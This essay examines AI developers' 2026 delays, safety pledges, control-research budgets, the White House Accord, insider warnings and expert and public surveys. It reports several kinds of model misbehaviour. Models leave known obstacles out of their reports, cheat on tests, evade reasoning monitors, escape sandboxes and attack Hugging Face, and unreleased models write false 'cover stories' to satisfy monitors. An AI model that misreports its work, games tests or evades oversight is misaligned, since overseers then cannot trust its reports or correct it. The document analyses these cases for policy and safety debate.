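OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions, investigate the root cause of its deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company did release GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with the same version number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions GPT-6.1 Sol's prices.

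GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. The launch announcement emphasises quality and cost: on a test of professional work, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the price. The safety results are in the system card, the technical report that OpenAI publishes with a model. It is quoted at length by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and it gives a much flatter picture:

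- **Following instructions:** GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work.
- **Reporting its work:** It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about.
- **Recognising tests:** It showed more signs of knowing that it was in an evaluation.
- **Monitoring:** In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.
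- **Resisting misuse:** Its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, had slipped, and OpenAI adjusted the model to compensate.

The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so readers cannot tell how far OpenAI improved on the version it shelved. GPT-6.2 seems to have returned to about the September level in staying within its authority. It also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers says the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Waiting for confirmation is at least part of what GPT-6.1 lacked.

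The second fault is less clearly fixed. An agent that leaves known obstacles out of its report gives its user a rosier account than the facts support, though it is not lying about what it did. Given the monitoring results, GPT-6.2 may also be harder to observe than GPT-6.

On thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenge grows. This may be too harsh on a model that does more work with no more misbehaviour per test. But on this evidence, OpenAI used the seven weeks to bring a bad model back to a level it had already accepted, and did not improve on it. OpenAI compensated with wider monitoring and tighter containment, which protect people from a model that misbehaves as long as the monitors keep working.

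### What Anthropic's six weeks are worth

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down before anything went wrong. Its cost in capability is also fairly easy to estimate. At 14 points a year, six weeks is worth

14 × 42/365 ≈ 1.6 points

on the Epoch index. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, so the delay amounts to about a third of that one step. It is also well inside the uncertainty of Epoch's own forecast, which allowed for an error of about five points either way. By METR's older measure, which doubled every seven months, six weeks adds about 15% to the length of the tasks a model can finish.

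The estimate could be too low. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's capability progress had nearly doubled over the past year, mainly through use of its own AI, though Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If Anthropic were moving at twice the usual rate, six weeks would correspond to a little over 3 points.

It could also be too high. The delay applies only to pretraining the next model, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, as OpenAI did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. Customers may not notice a gap until well into 2027, if at all.

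Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, and it would take almost nine six-week delays to add up to one year. According to Diario TI, he acknowledges that six weeks is small compared with the race, in which the American laboratories are usually a few months apart and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and a much larger share of a lead over OpenAI.

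The stronger argument for the delay is how Anthropic is using the time. Scripps News reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up computing systems that make its model weights harder to steal. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the problems were, but finding so many means the company has been looking for them.

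Amodei says Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The restart is therefore conditional, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition, and outsiders would need to know the test to check that decision.

The delay also has a cost on the stock market, because shareholders do not usually welcome news of a slower product. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company reached a value of $2 trillion that day, according to Scripps News. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, when the value had settled to around $1.3 trillion. Announcing it then was still easier than announcing it before the listing, when investors were deciding whether to buy.

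### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will use that model only for safety and alignment research, not for capabilities research. The waiting period is meant to keep a flawed model from immediately helping to design its successor.

If a company finishes such a model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would make its capability researchers use the previous model about 23% of the time. They would lose only the difference between the two models during the wait, which is small if the models are close in ability.

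Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he admits that his own company's is far shorter. Under his proposal, a company that produced a new model every 60 days would always do its capability research with a model at least one step behind its best, which would meaningfully slow that research. A 14-day wait is useful mainly because it gives testers two weeks without pressure from colleagues in a hurry to use the model.

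Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time without breaking its word.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in 2023, required the company to pause training if its models outgrew the safeguards it could provide. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing, in line with Russell's dilemma, that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on.

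Nine months later, in November, Anthropic delayed pretraining on its own, which was more cautious than its new policy required. Someone judging the company by that policy alone would have expected less restraint, but little now obliges Anthropic to delay again.

A written promise lets outsiders ask whether the condition for a pause has been met, and object if the company carries on. A purely voluntary delay shows outsiders that a company has stopped but gives them no standard for saying it should have stopped earlier. Legislators have also begun to use companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new laws build these frameworks into their reporting requirements. Where a law holds a company to its own framework, the company can reduce its legal obligations by editing the text.

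In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

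The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone hack a power station, criminals will use it, so keeping a similar model off the market prevents little extra harm. The same reasoning fails for control, because a rival's disobedient agent does not make OpenAI's agent safer, and a second disobedient agent adds to the danger. A better clause would apply only to harms that customers could already cause with another company's product.

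In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI added monitoring, required stronger evidence of alignment during training, and introduced safety cases, without knowing whether its rivals were doing as much. The clause would have allowed OpenAI to be less strict.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They reached no such agreement, and the annual rise in Epoch's index went from about 6 points to 14. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had not committed to slowing down alone. But frontier capability advanced a long way before OpenAI made its new, similar proposal for shared limits on superintelligence.

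OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models after their leaders called for a slower pace in September, according to a Washington Post report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Amodei has a reasonable answer, since he asked for rules that would bind every company and never offered to stop alone. Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with his essays. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws, according to TechCrunch. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, Diario TI reports.

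### Companies that kept their pace

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their delays than their competitors do, and both have had more embarrassing incidents to explain. Johnson writes that Google and Meta also had models escape their test environments in the summer of 2026. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have paused training in response, and Google kept releasing new Gemini models through October.

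Models from companies that did not slow down performed worse in Gray Swan's cheating tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, both available to customers, each cheated in more than half of their runs. Gray Swan could not test GPT-6.1 Astra, which never went on sale. That model may well have cheated less than those competitors were selling at the time.

The company that held a model back may have had stricter standards, better tests, or more to fear from another scandal after Hugging Face, rather than the worst model. Customers would then be mistaken to take the absence of delays at Google or xAI as a sign of better control.

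Anthropic was also among the companies that saw no need to pause in August, and it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September. By the end of November it was holding back releases, limiting internal use of one model and delaying pretraining. It may have changed course because it learned something in those three months, or because the mood of the industry changed.

A company can have good reasons not to slow down. Google DeepMind might have stronger containment than OpenAI, and a laboratory behind the leaders might reasonably judge that its models are less dangerous. A company that believes it has such a reason could publish the evidence, as OpenAI published its test results for Astra.

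### How much effort goes to control research

Safety work done during a delay needs people and computing power. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Diario TI reports that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capability research. These figures exclude staff who already worked in those areas.

The people Anthropic moves are still a modest part of the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding. If it employed 5,000 and moved 150, the change would affect 3% of the staff. The change is probably more important than its size implies, because the people who lead capability research know the most about how the next models will work, and Anthropic gives up their work on the next model when it moves them.

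OpenAI has reportedly moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to control research. How much that slows the company depends on how fast its supply of computing power grows. If the supply multiplies by g each year and the company moves a fraction f away from capability work, the rest catches up with its old level after

t = ln(1/(1 − f))/ln g

years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. If its computing power grows as fast, g is 3. Moving 5% then costs capability work about 17 days of growth, and moving 10% costs about 35 days. After that, capability researchers have as much computing power as before, and more every week.

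Growth in computing power also helps control research. If a company's total computing power triples each year, a control team with a fixed share of it gets three times as much each year, and a team whose share rises from 5% to 10% gets six times as much within 12 months. The risk is that the company cuts the share again when a product needs the chips.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that, over four years, it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share. The new figure of 5 to 10% is smaller, but it comes from a company with far more computing power. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced known failures cheaply, so even a small share can be useful.

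Companies can easily inflate safety spending figures by counting loosely. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of 20% applies only to the model activity it monitors, so if that activity used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take about 5% of the total. A company could also spend heavily on monitoring its current systems and hardly anything on research meant to produce better ways to control future ones. Public figures would be more useful if companies reported monitoring and control research separately every quarter, each as a share of all computing power and with consistent definitions.

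Nobody knows what share would be enough. If alignment mainly needs careful fixes to known failures, 10% may be plenty. If it needs new science, doubling the chips might help much less than doubling the good ideas, and time would be the scarce resource.

### Deadlines under the White House Accord

The US government has attached deadlines to some of these voluntary steps. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

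The deadlines are more useful than another pause by OpenAI would be, because they apply to the companies that kept their pace as well as the ones that slowed down. It will be easy for outsiders to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to check whether the auditor may see internal models and whether it may publish its findings. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose an undemanding one.

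These deadlines do not limit training. Anthropic could restart pretraining in early January, before the minimum standards are due, and any competitor that never stopped could continue.

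## Statements by insiders and surveys of experts and the public

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for limits on AI came from people who build it. They have seen models and test results that outsiders have not, so their warnings can contain information that published measurements lack. Their jobs, shares and reputations also depend on what the public believes about those models.

### The employees' letter

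On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, OpenAI's head of safety, Google DeepMind's vice president in charge of AI safety, and Amodei.

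The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI, in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They saw "a real risk" that AI will speed up until people can no longer understand or control it. Someone could share this worry about having too little time and still believe that today's models are under control.

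Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approved of the sentence about losing control but thought the letter as a whole was too soft. He suspected the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models escaping from their test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise because it let more people sign. The ambiguity also means the number of signatures measures support for the mildest reading. Dean Ball, the policy writer who came up with the $5 trillion cyberattack example, had joined OpenAI by then. He signed the letter but said it was unclear whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

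Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the number of signatures from each company with its staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages do not measure how many staff agree with the letter. The LinkedIn totals include people who work in sales or law, and someone who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their career or never heard of the letter. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, so outsiders cannot tell what those people work on.

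Some signatories' comments are more useful than the total because they are specific. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Outsiders can partly check that claim against published research on models that recognise tests.

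### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said executives often choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right.

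As a former employee, Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues said in private, so his account supports the second premise of the reassuring argument, that companies know uncontrolled AI would be a disaster. It cannot show that his colleagues are right about the danger. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk.

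Fortune quotes a researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the warnings were only marketing, the people who know the technology best should be calmer in private than in public, but both accounts describe the reverse. Senior employees may also be more concerned because many people joined Anthropic early out of an existing fear of AI, and those people are now senior.

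Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He argued for slowing down because of AI's recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He therefore warned that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

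Outsiders can check his second reason fairly well, because METR and Redwood Research studied the attack and published their findings. His first reason rests partly on what he can see inside Anthropic. The public evidence on it is mixed. The newest models are above Epoch's trend line, but Google DeepMind measured no significant speed-up of its own in October.

The 6-to-12-month warning also assumes that capability will rise while misalignment stays the same. Misalignment might instead fall. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra never pursued the forbidden targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to reach in more than half of runs. Misalignment might equally get worse or become harder to detect. Amodei wrote only that a swarm *could* be capable of this, so the absence of such an incident in 2027 would not prove him wrong. Evaluators could test the claim more directly by checking whether a team of agents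 can spread through a sealed copy of a large network and resist attempts to remove it.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to cheat or deceive in ways worth studying. He thinks researchers could make good use of the extra time now, because they have plenty of misbehaviour to learn from.

The other leading companies soon agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Agreeing in public required very little of them. Eleven weeks later, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

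### What staff told Axios

The July letter and Amodei's essay were mainly about the near future, but the sources in the Axios report of 24 November described an existing shortfall in control. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies' strongest unreleased models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

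Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had run the tests themselves and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Mills also does not report which tests the models failed, or how often. "Impossible to contain" could mean that agents escape from every sandbox the company builds, or that they escaped from one and nobody has yet found the flaw that let them out.

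Two dozen people are also a tiny fraction of the two companies' combined staff, which was about 16,000 on LinkedIn in July. Journalists look for people who have something to say, and worried employees have more reason to talk. The report is therefore a poor guide to how common serious concern is, though it is good evidence that such concern exists.

Some of the sources' claims have since gained support. VandeHei and Allen note that Amodei's November essay confirmed delays to Anthropic's releases and to its next pretraining run. This supports what the sources said about the companies' decisions, but it does not confirm that any model was impossible to control. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a milder version of the hidden reasoning, and found the model better than its predecessor at evading some monitors.

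IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas as saying that the public deserves to hear directly from these employees. A congressional committee could learn more by asking them which model and test were involved and how many failures occurred, and by requesting the records.

### Who gains from a warning

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council and formerly the White House's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using its warnings for regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules for one's own benefit. In his view, Anthropic frightens the government into passing laws that only large companies can afford to obey. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the leading companies may want regulation to protect their position and keep out competitors.

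Sacks's argument depends on fixed costs, which are about the same for companies of any size. In a made-up example, a safety law that costs every AI developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that sells $20 billion of AI a year, and 40% from one that sells $50 million. Sacks adds that the burden would fall heavily on businesses that use many small custom models, while a big laboratory has a single family of models to test.

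He also thinks government approval would take too long. In August he compared it to a DMV, the American office where drivers queue for licences, and said China would win while American models waited in line, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, had helped his case the month before. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants "permissionless innovation", with the government addressing specific risks.

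In May 2025 Sacks called AI growing beyond human control a legitimate worry, but said that companies were hyping it to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". That claim was more reasonable then than it is now that AI agents have broken into real companies, though the evidence still falls well short of a swarm that takes over the internet. Sacks also fears that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a being with moral status, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

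Amodei answered the charge on X in August, in a reply reproduced by The Code. He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The testing Anthropic has proposed to the government is also stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones, and pacing would slow the leaders while their competitors caught up.

This is a good answer to the fixed-cost argument. With an exemption below $500 million of revenue, the hypothetical $20 million law would never cost a company more than 4% of its revenue. But an exemption also reduces safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Amodei's reply also leaves some suspicion about Anthropic's lobbying, since the company's own draft bill would have overridden state AI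 laws. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* says that a safety bill the company proposed would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

A warning can also help a leading company by advertising how powerful its models are. But customers may hesitate to buy from a company whose staff say its models are hard to control, and people suing it can quote the warning to argue that the company foresaw the harm.

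Anthropic's share price does not show which effect is larger. IBTimes UK reports that the shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they rose by more than 10% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay and asked the government for power to halt dangerous training. Investors may have been reacting to other news on both days.

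People who play down the risk have financial interests too. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang called the fears a distraction. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use for training and would lose sales in a general slowdown. Huang also said that the laboratories should be shut down if their models prove unsafe.

Reed Albergotti, a journalist who covers the industry, concluded from many years of listening to companies that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking" (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, but this is weak evidence of sincerity. Companies have little to lose by listing remote dangers in such documents, and they do so partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

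Amodei's sincerity matters less than either side suggests, because people can check his claims against incidents and experiments that do not depend on his motives. Similarly, a locksmith who says that the locks on a street are bad wants to sell new ones, but the locks may still be bad, and anyone who doubts him can test them.

### Critics who doubt Anthropic's caution

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety helped launch a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, exploiting a reputation for safety while weakening its promises, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

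The signatories are an unusual mixture. They include Soares; Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development; Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. Some of them compete with Anthropic, so the question of motive applies here too. Many others are mathematicians, philosophers and lawyers with no obvious stake in the market and no inside view of Anthropic's models.

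The critics' accusations concern conduct that outsiders can check. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing with the US financial regulator lists as a potential competitive advantage a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of "boasting to prospective investors" about a technology that they warn could cause human extinction.

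Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian governments, so it is better to build it carefully. Whether this excuses Anthropic depends on whether a careful company makes the race safer by joining it or only makes it faster. Anthropic could also be the most careful of the leading companies and still not be careful enough. The Future of Life Institute gave it the highest overall grade of any company in its index, but that grade was a C+, and the company got a D+ for existential safety, eWeek reports.

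Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm AI does today, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. Much of this harm is misuse, which a company can fail to prevent even if its models do exactly what users tell them.

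### Surveys about speed

Surveys can reach people who would not sign a letter or call a journalist. Some ask how fast AI will improve, some ask whether people will lose control of it, and others ask what people want companies or governments to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in past forecasting contests). In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

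These dates do not necessarily contradict Amodei, because the panel was answering a different question. An AI could break into computers without outperforming the best tax lawyers and film editors, and one that automates AI research might still be poor at many other jobs. The panel also answered before the events of the summer.

In an earlier round in 2025, the panel considered a rapid-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. Gizmodo reported that the experts gave it a 23% chance. One explained, "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years", a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

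The question's wording makes that figure hard to interpret. The institute asked the experts to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid," one of three scenarios, best matched what had happened. If the evidence were ambiguous, a quarter of the panel might choose "rapid" even though that scenario had not fully come true. A critic also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed very capable AI, which left no suitable answer for anyone who expected less.

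Insiders and outsiders seem to differ about how fast AI will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to work at a laboratory.

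### Surveys about losing control

Twenty of those 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were not a random sample, and David Krueger, one of the three interviewers, later signed the statement against Anthropic. The result still shows that the worry was common among prominent researchers almost a year before the Hugging Face attack. The interviewees most often raised fears that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view.

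In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered questions in October 2023. For one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

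People can accurately quote the mean to alarm others or the median to reassure them. If seven researchers answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean about 16%, because the 70% answer raises the mean a lot without affecting the median. So the typical researcher thought disaster unlikely, but a minority thought it quite likely.

The question also combines two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. In a separate survey of people who work on existential risk, one respondent put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significantly greater danger. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give Grace and colleagues very different numbers. Critics add that knowing how to build AI does not make someone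 good at forecasting human extinction.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and their version of the question added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded".

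The 2023 figures reflect what researchers thought before agents could do much. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. That survey also predates the incidents of 2026. A new survey could ask researchers something closer to their own work, such as whether they could stop every copy of an agent within an hour.

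### What the public wants, and whom it trusts

In October 2025 campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Their polling found that 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the campaigners had an interest in the result and few people object to a condition like "safe and controllable".

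A poll on banning superintelligence measures what people want, not what they expect to happen or how they judge particular companies. Someone who trusts Anthropic completely might still favour a ban because a less careful competitor could build superintelligence first, while someone who distrusts every AI company might oppose it because they have even less trust in the government that would enforce it. To measure trust, pollsters would have to ask about it directly, for example whether people believe a company when it says that a model is safe. Even then, the answers would reflect the company's reputation, since hardly anyone polled would have seen its test results.
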